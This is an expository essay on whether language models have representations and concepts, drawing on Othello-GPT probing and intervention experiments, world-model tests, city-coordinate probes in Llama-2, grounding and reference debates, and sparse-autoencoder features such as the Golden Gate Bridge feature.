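To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed it. In one example, E6 held a white disc. They altered the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black, while the rest of the board stayed the same. Later layers could restore the original colour, so the researchers repeated the change in each one. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if E6 really were black, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

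Over 1,000 such cases, the unaltered network made an average of 2.68 errors by this standard, and the altered network made 0.12. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These boards cannot have appeared in the network's training data, so the altered activations cannot simply have matched those of some familiar game.

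Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a single addition at each layer:

a′ = a + αv

Here *a* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction the probe learned for "mine" on the square in question, and α sets how far to push the activations along *v*. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Pushing towards "empty" instead of "mine" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

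### Information and use

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed a way to use probes and interventions to test claims about representation in language models, and Millière and Buckner build on it. Under this proposal, an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the thing.

Information here has a precise meaning. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information, which for a state R and a feature z is

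I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R, the state, is known. If E6 is equally likely to be mine, yours or empty, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An activation pattern that determined which of the three it was would carry all 1.58 bits, and an unrelated pattern would carry none. Probes test this condition.

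Information is common, however, and probes did better than chance even on the untrained Othello-GPT. It also runs in both directions. Fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, but nobody thinks that a fire represents its smoke. Harding therefore also requires that the system use the information, which interventions can test. The behaviour has to change in the way the supposed content predicts. Scrambling the activations would also alter the predicted moves, but it would not produce the legal moves for a board with E6 flipped. Othello-GPT clearly meets both conditions.

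### Why the possibility of error needs a function

The example of the red and white walls showed that a state cannot simply represent whatever causes it. A standard example about a frog shows that adding the use condition does not solve the problem. Suppose that flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's brain, bees occasionally cause it too, and the frog snaps either way. Both the causes and the use then fit the content "fly or bee", so on this account a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

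The usual remedy is again to appeal to function. Natural selection favoured this state in frogs because it responded to flies and so helped them eat. Its function is therefore to detect flies, and it misfires when a bee sets it off. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives the states of a neural network functions in the same way, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They think it makes no difference that mutations are random and adjustments to weights are not, since both processes set a standard for what counts as working normally. On this view, the "E6 is mine" state in Othello-GPT has the function of tracking who owns E6, because tracking this improved the model's predictions. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have suggested, more tentatively, that training on a board game can supply the right kind of history under certain conditions.

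A state's function does not fully settle what the state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving objects and evolved because it helped toads catch flies. A toad that snaps at a bee makes a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving objects. Othello-GPT's states can similarly be interpreted in more than one way. Because training rewarded correct predictions of moves, their function might be to track the discs, or only to track whatever about the discs affects which moves are legal.

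### Testing for misrepresentation on one square

Millière and Buckner's test for whether a false state caused a wrong verb can also be applied to Othello, given a theory of what a state is supposed to track. Suppose it is Black's turn, D6 and E6 hold black discs, and F6 is empty. Playing on F6 would trap nothing along that row. Suppose it would trap nothing in any other direction either, so the move is illegal, but the network predicts it anyway.

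A possible explanation is that the network misrepresents E6 as White's. If E6 were white, a black disc on F6 would trap it against D6, and the move would be legal. Researchers can check this in two steps:

1. They apply the probe for E6 to the activations. If it gives "mine", which is correct, the mistake came from somewhere else. If it gives "yours", the explanation survives.
2. They push the activations for E6 from "yours" to "mine" and leave the other squares alone. If F6 then drops out of the predictions, the false state probably caused the mistake.

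Li and colleagues' interventions run this test in reverse. They changed a true state to a false one, and the model made the mistakes that a player who had misread that square would make. Researchers could run the test forwards on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which makes many illegal predictions without any intervention. David Chalmers regards Harding's condition on misrepresentation as a check on theories of content, not as part of what gives a state its content, and Millière and Buckner agree.

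### Structural correspondence

According to another family of theories, called theories of structural correspondence, the states of a mind or a network can represent a domain when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in the domain. In the same way, the dots on a map of Toronto stand for places in the city because the distances and directions between the dots mirror those between the places.

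Such correspondences are very common. Someone could pair the cracks in a large enough pavement with the streets of Toronto so that some relation among the cracks matched the street plan, but the pavement would not represent the city. Nicholas Shea and others therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success at a task must depend on it. Yetman makes a similar point about information in general. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing a traveller does with the map depends on that information.

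When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of Othello-GPT's probes for all the squares, the plot looked somewhat like the board, with neighbouring squares close together. The resemblance was clearer than for an untrained network. Millière and Buckner take the interventions as evidence that the network exploits this sort of correspondence. The interventions do show that the network uses the state of each square. But flipping E6 doesn't change how the squares are arranged, so it is less clear that the network's success depends on the arrangement. A more direct test would be to disturb the relations between squares and check whether the network then made errors about which discs lie in a line.

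### From Othello to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as a case study in arguing that LLMs have representations. They take five conditions from different theories and argue that LLMs meet all five. Three of these are information, causal influence on behaviour, and a history of selection. A fourth is structural correspondence, for which they cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3. The prompt showed grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1. After examples that covered only north and east, GPT-3 could also answer correctly for south and west. This suggests that it already had a connected set of directions, which the examples tied to the grid.

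Goldstein and Levinstein's last condition, which comes from Jerry Fodor, is that representations must influence behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. They are more cautious about whether the Othello model meets this condition, because the rules of the game work rather like a grammar, allowing some sequences and forbidding others, and a network could model them without any grasp of causes in the physical world. They also cite studies of LLMs. In one, Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether objects in short stories counted as, for example, mops or pencils. GPT-4's answers depended more on an object's physical structure and how someone used it than on why it was made or what the user wanted. A theory of human concepts predicts the same pattern for people, so GPT-4 may have been relying on a similar model of causes.

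Some critics describe LLMs as little more than look-up tables with an element of chance. Yetman argues that this cannot explain some of what LLMs do, and that representation is the only viable explanation left. On Yetman's account, a state R of a system represents a feature if four conditions hold: R carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. For example, a squirrel may reach a bird feeder from many starting points, despite various obstacles. This is easier to explain by a representation of where the feeder is than by a separate account of the squirrel's nerves and muscles for each route.

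Yetman requires robustness rather than success, because someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost but is still holding a map. The conditions do not include the possibility of error. Yetman presents them as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether each is necessary, so a state could qualify as a representation before anyone had a theory of its function. The conclusion leaves open whether LLMs represent the wider world or only text, and whether any of their representations are beliefs.

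Ruling out a look-up table shows that the network has representations only if there is no third possibility. A large collection of rules of thumb seems to be a third possibility, because such rules also apply to games the network has never seen.

### Many local rules

A 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT by Lin and colleagues found that the network seemed to combine a very large number of narrow rules, some of which conflict, rather than apply one general procedure for trapping discs. An invented example of such a rule is "if B4 is yours and C4 is mine, A4 is legal". Millière and Buckner discuss this analysis, as do Goldstein and Levinstein, who concede that relying on such rules may make the network's behaviour less like that of a mind, which would apply a few principles to what it represents.

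Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of something similar. If the network computed the board first and then the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board, even when they counted only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in a game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be good enough. Yet flipping a square in the network's representation of the board during the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The network apparently uses the board alongside the simpler rules.

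These rules are only a partial alternative to representation. The invented rule about A4 takes as input who owns B4 and C4, so something in the network has to supply that information.

### Taxi routes and detours

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a model of the board than it looks. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

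Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different positions, the model should allow, after each sequence, the continuations that are legal only from that position (distinction). The researchers applied the tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. The last column gives the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with a random legal one.

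| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, at least 96% of each network's routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random mistakes added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes do not explain the result.

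LLMs did poorly on these tests too. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning it often treated two sets of clues differently even when they allowed exactly the same seating plans.

Millière and Buckner cite this paper to support the view that Othello-GPT has only a "bag of heuristics", but its Othello results are mixed. The version trained on championship games failed both tests, and it failed as soon as detours were introduced. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours. Nanda and colleagues intervened on this second version, so the best evidence for representation comes from a network that did well on both tests.

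### Planets and unfamiliar tasks

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network does when it has to learn something new. Any system that learns from a few examples must generalise from them in some ways rather than others, and a network with a model of planetary motion should generalise in ways that fit the laws of motion. The researchers trained a network on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

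They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fit the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search found the correct law every time when they used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

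The force test may be harsher than it looks, because the force on a planet depends directly on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its path around the sun. A network that only has to predict paths would barely improve its predictions by tracking mass. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately without a theory of force. The network could likewise represent where the planets are, and perhaps the shapes of their orbits, without representing anything Newtonian.

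In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the Othello position, then checked how they labelled other games. A network of the same general type as Othello-GPT, already trained on Othello, scored 0.70 for labelling games alike when they led to the same board and 0.62 for telling different boards apart (1 is perfect). A network with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello-trained networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

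This supports the narrower reading, on which the network's states track only what matters for the next move. The probe results are evidence against that reading, because the probes recover nearly all 64 squares, including discs that make no difference to the next move. The experiments also measure different things, since retraining shows what a network relies on when it learns a new task, while flipping a square shows what a state does in the task the network already performs.

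### Representation without a coherent model

Whether these failures count against representation depends on the claim. Millière and Buckner define a world model minimally, as a representation that preserves the structure of some domain and affects behaviour. Some researchers also expect a world model to be coherent as a whole, or to let a system try out possible futures before it acts. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out sequences of moves, although a network trained on chess seems to look several moves ahead. A single state can represent that E6 belongs to the player to move without overall coherence or lookahead. The interventions directly support the claim that a state represents this, and finding that many narrow rules use the state does not undermine it.

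Vafa and colleagues showed that a probe can find the current intersection in the Manhattan networks' activations, but they did not change the activations to see whether the network's directions to the taxi would change too. Their compression results give some reason to doubt that they would. If a state that stood for the intersection were guiding the network, the taxi's route to that intersection should not affect which continuations the network allows, yet it often did. In this case incoherence is evidence against the representation itself, or at least against the idea that it represents only the taxi's location.

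Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in cases of failure LLMs may have extremely complex representations that depend heavily on context. That may be true, but anyone who defends this view has to say in advance what a state stands for in each context. Otherwise any mistake could count as a correct representation of something else, as the frog's mistake does if its state means "fly or bee".

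## City coordinates in a text-trained model, and whether text can be about the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered the approximate locations of thousands of places from the activations of a model trained only on text. Such a model's only contact with Tokyo is through text, and sentences that mention Tokyo do not determine where it is in the way that a list of Othello moves determines the position on the board.

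They used the base versions of Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta. They fed in the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of items with dates. For each layer they fitted a linear probe by finding the weights *W* that minimise

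‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here *A* holds the activations, one row per name, and *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates. The constant λ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. These are the R² scores on names that were not in the probe's training data, where 1 means no error and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| What the probe predicted | Model with 7 billion weights | Model with 70 billion weights |
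|---|---|---|
| Location in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of a news headline | 0.564 | 0.746 |

More powerful probes did hardly any better. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude also made little difference, so the information seems to be present whenever the name appears. However, putting ten random tokens before the name made the information harder to recover.

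### Countries or coordinates

A probe could get a good score even if the model had no coordinates. Suppose the model only registers which country a place is in. The probe could then learn the latitude of each country during its own training and compute

latitude = Σ (average latitude of country *c*) × (1 if the place is in *c*, otherwise 0)

This would put every Japanese city at the centre of Japan, which is accurate enough on a world map, but the geographic information would be in the probe, not the model.

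Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a country out of the probe's training data and then asking the probe to locate places there. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the average of its training data but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into ours. They concede that the model might instead combine coarser categories that cross national borders. For New York, the error with a borough left out was 0.433, not far from random guessing.

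### What the interventions changed

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons, or units of the network, whose activity followed location or date. They gave the smallest model prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. Fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for all three works.

For location, Gurnee and Tegmark ran a less informative test. They set a "space neuron" to zero and looked for the passages where the model's predictions got worse. With one neuron, the worst cases were mostly about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. With another, several were sentences such as one calling a city one of the oldest in Europe. This shows that the neurons affect the output, and latitude is useful for predicting climate, but a neuron that merely responded to tropical places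 would give much the same result. Gurnee and Tegmark did not shift a city's coordinates and check whether the model then put it in another country, the equivalent of flipping a square in Othello-GPT. That experiment would be worth doing because a probe could locate the taxi in networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes, even though the street map implied by their directions was impossible.

### A map of places or a map of words

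Writers often mention neighbouring places together. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that used such patterns to recover the rough relative positions of well-known cities. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A network that had learned only how place names occur together would therefore contain something very like a map.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) sets out two possible explanations for why a model's states mirror the locations of cities. The model may use the states to keep track of locations. Or the states may track the statistics of place names, and mirror the locations only because the statistics do. A probe would succeed in either case. Some philosophers and linguists think only the statistical explanation could be true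 of a model trained on text.

### The octopus and the dictionary

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for this in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. It has never come across a coconut, and nothing in the signals could connect "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus does not understand its replies, however sensible they look, and that LLMs are in the same position.

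Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually fail, for instance if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that LLMs often give plausible answers to such questions, and they consider an octopus whose deception the islanders never discover. The argument still applies to this octopus, because its main claim is that the islanders supply all the meaning, however well the octopus performs.

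Coelho Mollo and Millière trace the worry to Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. He was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he proposed using neural networks to help connect the symbols to sensory input.

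Coelho Mollo and Millière think LLMs have Harnad's problem too, with lists of numbers in place of symbols, but that sensory input would not solve it. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "football" to images and kicking movements. But it would still have only recordings, and something would have to explain why the recordings are about footballs. If this is right, training on images as well as text, which is now common, does not by itself answer the octopus argument. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text, but that is a difference of degree.

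### Names that refer without contact

People often refer to things they have never encountered. On externalist theories of reference, which go back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers to someone because a chain of uses leads back to that person, and a speaker can join the chain while knowing almost nothing about them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to LLMs. In one of their examples, Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people and can use it to refer to Peano, even though her only belief about him is false. LLMs are likewise trained on words with a history of referring to things, so a model's words may refer to those things too, provided that the model counts as part of the community that uses the words.

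Critics focus on that proviso. Kripke required that a person who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that although externalism lets Lucy refer without knowledge, it doesn't follow that she could refer without intentions. Millière and Buckner report two replies. Koch argues that an LLM's design can take the place of the intention, because it ensures that the model goes on using words as they were used in its training text. Pepp drops the requirement, citing involuntary reference and the way children use names. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks more generally whether reference requires human involvement with the world or whether human reference is just one form of reference.

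Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about the words a model produces. Even if they are right, "Tokyo" in a chatbot's answer could refer to Tokyo without anything inside the network representing where Tokyo is. The word also refers to Tokyo in a photocopied atlas, though nothing in the photocopier represents the city's location.

### Meaning from relations between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there are no such machines. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those roles. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something like this for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they combine with other expressions.

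Place names are a harder case because the relations between places in Middle-earth form a coherent layout, just as the relations between real cities do. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so coherence does not determine which one describes our world. At least some of the names must be connected to actual places in another way. Inherited reference could connect them, and the relations could then determine what the other names refer to, but this brings back the dispute about intentions.

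Millière and Buckner also question whether learning which words follow which gives a model conceptual roles or only an imitation of them. Conceptual roles are supposed to be roles in inference, such as the inference from "Tokyo is in Japan" to "Tokyo is in Asia."

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own answer applies two conditions familiar from Othello-GPT, information and function. In the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that a text-trained model's states can meet both conditions with respect to the world outside language.

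The information can come indirectly. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and an LLM also learns from what people have written. Williams sees an obstacle, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there are coconuts nearby. This matters less for the locations of cities, because a description of the train journey from Tokyo to Osaka gives information about where the cities are even if someone wrote it in Paris.

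Selection is the harder condition. Patrick Butlin, whom Millière and Buckner cite, doubts that predicting tokens could give a model's states a function that concerns the world. Pretraining rewards the likely continuation of a text, whether or not it is true. To illustrate this, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears of it, so people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Pretraining would still reward a model for writing "Warsaw".

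According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, posttraining changes the standard because human raters judge a model's answers partly by their truthfulness. States then persist because they contribute to true answers. Williams agrees that a model trained this way has the task of giving true answers, and so makes a mistake if it answers "Warsaw" after the move. The raters are trying to judge the facts, and when they succeed, the facts explain the reward. This is a reply to the possible objection that raters can reward only what they take to be true, and that the model's real task is therefore to please them.

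This argument does not cover the city coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark found, because their models had not been trained on human feedback. For such models, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a few worked examples in a prompt can temporarily give the model a task with a factual standard, such as matching colour names to numerical codes. Their suggestion that predicting moves can be enough in a board game is harder to extend to geography, because a base model also has to predict novels, mistakes and lies.

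In a blog post on the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss newer systems that learn from images, language and robot movements together. At least some of these systems' states persist because they help to bring about a result in the physical world, which is a more direct version of the selection that Coelho Mollo and Millière look for in chatbots. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved the grounding problem. Cojocariu holds that grounding is something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them, so a history of selection cannot provide it.

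### Testing the city map

Williams instead appeals to structural correspondence, and splits the requirement that a system exploit it into two parts. The model's processing must depend on the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations between the things themselves.

For the first, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capitals. They found a fixed list of numbers that a model added to its activations to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same numbers to the activations for other countries, the model tended to move towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, though in 37% of cases nothing changed. Williams speculates that the model works out the step from one country to its capital and repeats it for another. If so, the answer depends on the relation between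 two of the model's internal states as well as on each state separately.

The closest test of the city coordinates themselves is a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Williams also discusses. They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two smaller models, then pushed a city's activations away from its correct position. The models got markedly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations closer to the correct position helped only a little. Gurnee and Tegmark did not carry out this kind of intervention, and the results make it hard to maintain that the models don't use the coordinates.

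The experiment does not show that the coordinates stand for places. Both models were trained only to predict text, so Williams thinks it should have measured how well they predicted text rather than whether they named the right country. It also tested only one of the rival correspondences. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit the real world in one condition and the statistics of words in the other, and checking which adjustment improves its performance more. The test needs cases where the real world and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". For locations, researchers could use distant cities that are often mentioned together, such as London and New York, and neighbouring towns that rarely are.

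Until someone runs that test, Williams's conditions are only partly met. The correspondence exists, and there is some evidence that models use the corresponding states. It remains open whether this use succeeds because the states match the Earth or because they match the way people write about it. The answer could also be neither, since Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that LLMs divide up the world in ways that do not line up with human concepts. A state might track some mixture of where a place is and how people write about it.

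### Libraries and new names

The words an LLM writes could be meaningful even if none of its internal states represents anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) build on ideas from the psychologist Alison Gopnik to develop such a view, which they call bibliotechnism. It treats LLMs as a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It also refers to him in every printed copy, and in a photocopy that a faulty machine makes by accident. These copies have *derivative* meaning, which comes from the original.

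LLMs are not simply copying, since most of the sentences they write are new, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can still inherit its meaning from existing text. Suppose a program replaces the names in sentences with other names and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of a meaningful sentence. If a program that drew words at random happened to produce the same string, the string would mean nothing as a whole. Whether the string inherits meaning depends on whether the process that produced it is sensitive to the right features of its source. LLMs are sensitive to whether text makes sense, since they produce sensible text when trained on sensible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

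New names are more of a problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. They also proposed a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so that the things named are new too. They did not test this thoroughly and assumed that LLMs could do it.

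A bibliotechnist has to find a human source for the new reference. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that human feedback is the source, because they expect that base models could do the tasks too. If the source were the developers' intentions, two identical models built for different purposes would differ in whether their words mean anything. Another candidate is the user's intention that the name refer to whoever fits the description. But Lederman and Mahowald judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, with no user to intend it. They find an appeal to readers more promising, although a reader can also make sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

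They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model will answer further questions about Marion Starlight. According to interpretationism, being the best explanation of behaviour makes such an attribution true, so anyone who thinks that theory might be true should become somewhat more confident that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions.

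The step depends heavily on the random prompt. A bibliotechnist could deny that the name refers to anyone in that case, and say that it seems to because readers can work out whom the description fits. Pepp takes an intermediate position, as Millière and Buckner report, that introducing a name may require only a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, which an LLM might acquire by processing its text.

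### "It only predicts tokens"

The redescription fallacy is the inference that an LLM does nothing but predict tokens because developers trained it to do that. It is a cruder argument than the octopus, and it fails even for the base models in the city case, which had no posttraining. A model may predict "Warsaw" because it has stored that the word often follows "the capital of Poland is", because it applies a general step from countries to capitals, or because it uses something like a map. "It predicts the next token" is true in all three cases, so it doesn't rule any of them out. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict moves, and it came to track the board.

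Training can still limit a model, which cannot have learned of an event that left no trace in its training data. Mathematical results also show that a network of a given design cannot solve some problems. Each of these arguments derives a specific limit from a specific feature of the training or design, and can be checked.

A sceptic can avoid the fallacy and still argue that the statistics of words explain LLMs' behaviour better than meaning does. Millière and Buckner attribute a view of this kind to Titus. This is a claim about mechanisms, so experiments such as the one Williams proposes could count against it. Bender and Koller can also keep their definition of meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. On that definition, even a perfect internal map would not make a model's words meaningful unless the model also had intentions.

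Butlin's doubt also remains, because it concerns what counts as a mistake, not which mechanisms a model can have. A sceptic could grant that a base model contains a detailed map of Poland and uses it, yet deny that the map becomes wrong when the capital moves, since the model was only supposed to predict what people write. Williams's account allows a reply. A model might predict text by first representing the facts and then adjusting for the writer, for instance when it continues a story told by someone who is bad at geography. Its representation of the facts could then be mistaken even when its prediction was right.

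## A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and whether models have concepts

A thinker can use a concept repeatedly to recognise things, draw conclusions and form new thoughts, so a concept is more than a representation of one city or one square of a board. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, identified a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and seemed to do some of what a concept does. It responded to the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had used only text to find it.

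The researchers then held the direction's activity at ten times its normal maximum. Before the change, when asked about its physical form, the model said that it was an AI and had none. Afterwards it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of this model, "Golden Gate Claude", whose answers kept returning to the bridge.

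The experiment resembles flipping a square in Othello-GPT, but the result is stranger. Othello-GPT predicted the moves that would have been legal on the altered board. Here the model said it was the bridge, whereas a person who can't stop thinking about a bridge doesn't conclude that they are one. The experiment set the direction to ten times its maximum, far outside the range in which the model learned to use it. This is good evidence that the direction promotes talk of the bridge, but weaker evidence about what it does when the model reads ordinary text.

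### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Most neurons respond in several unrelated contexts, so it is hard to find concepts by examining neurons one at a time. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the network can give each feature its own direction. The features interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm as long as only a few are active at once.

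A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull these overlapping features apart. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the LLM on a large amount of text and record its activations *a* at one layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer.
2. An encoder turns *a* into a much longer list of feature activities, fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·a + cᵢ), where the numbers in eᵢ and cᵢ are learned. When feature *i* is off, fᵢ is zero.
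3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up feature directions: â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first part of this sum is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second part penalises active features, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with few of them. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the real ones.

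A probe needs labelled examples of the property it looks for, but a sparse autoencoder does not, and nobody decides beforehand which features it should find. Someone has to interpret the features afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. Anthropic lists features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium and immunology, among many others. To hold a feature at a chosen level *t*, researchers change the activations to

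a′ = a + (t − fᵢ)dᵢ

This is much the same operation as the one that Nanda and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, except that there a probe supplied the direction.

### Sorting cases

On most accounts, having a concept requires some combination of three abilities: distinguishing what falls under it from what does not, drawing inferences with it, and combining it freely with other concepts.

To test whether the feature responds specifically to the bridge, Templeton and colleagues had a more capable model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations fitted its label. The strong activations all fitted well. The weak ones were less specific, and some were on text about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is misleading, because most of the time the feature is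 active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had pointed out that the strongest activations influence the model's behaviour most.

Whether weak activity counts as a mistake depends on what it does. If a mention of Alcatraz reminds someone of the bridge, they have not mistaken Alcatraz for the bridge. If weak activity works like a reminder, the feature may still distinguish the bridge from other things. It is also harder to test whether a feature responds every time it should. The Wikipedia sentences are a basic check, but Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring this more rigorously.

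Another feature, for errors in computer code, allows a clearer test because there are facts about which code is faulty. The experiments in *Scaling Monosemanticity* began with a short Python program with the name "right" misspelt as "rihgt". The feature was active on the misspelt name, and on the same error in two other programming languages, C and Scheme. It did not respond to "rihgt" in walking directions written in English, so it does not simply detect typing errors. It also responded to division by zero and to a function that received a negative number where it needed a positive one. These mistakes look nothing alike, but they all make the program fail.

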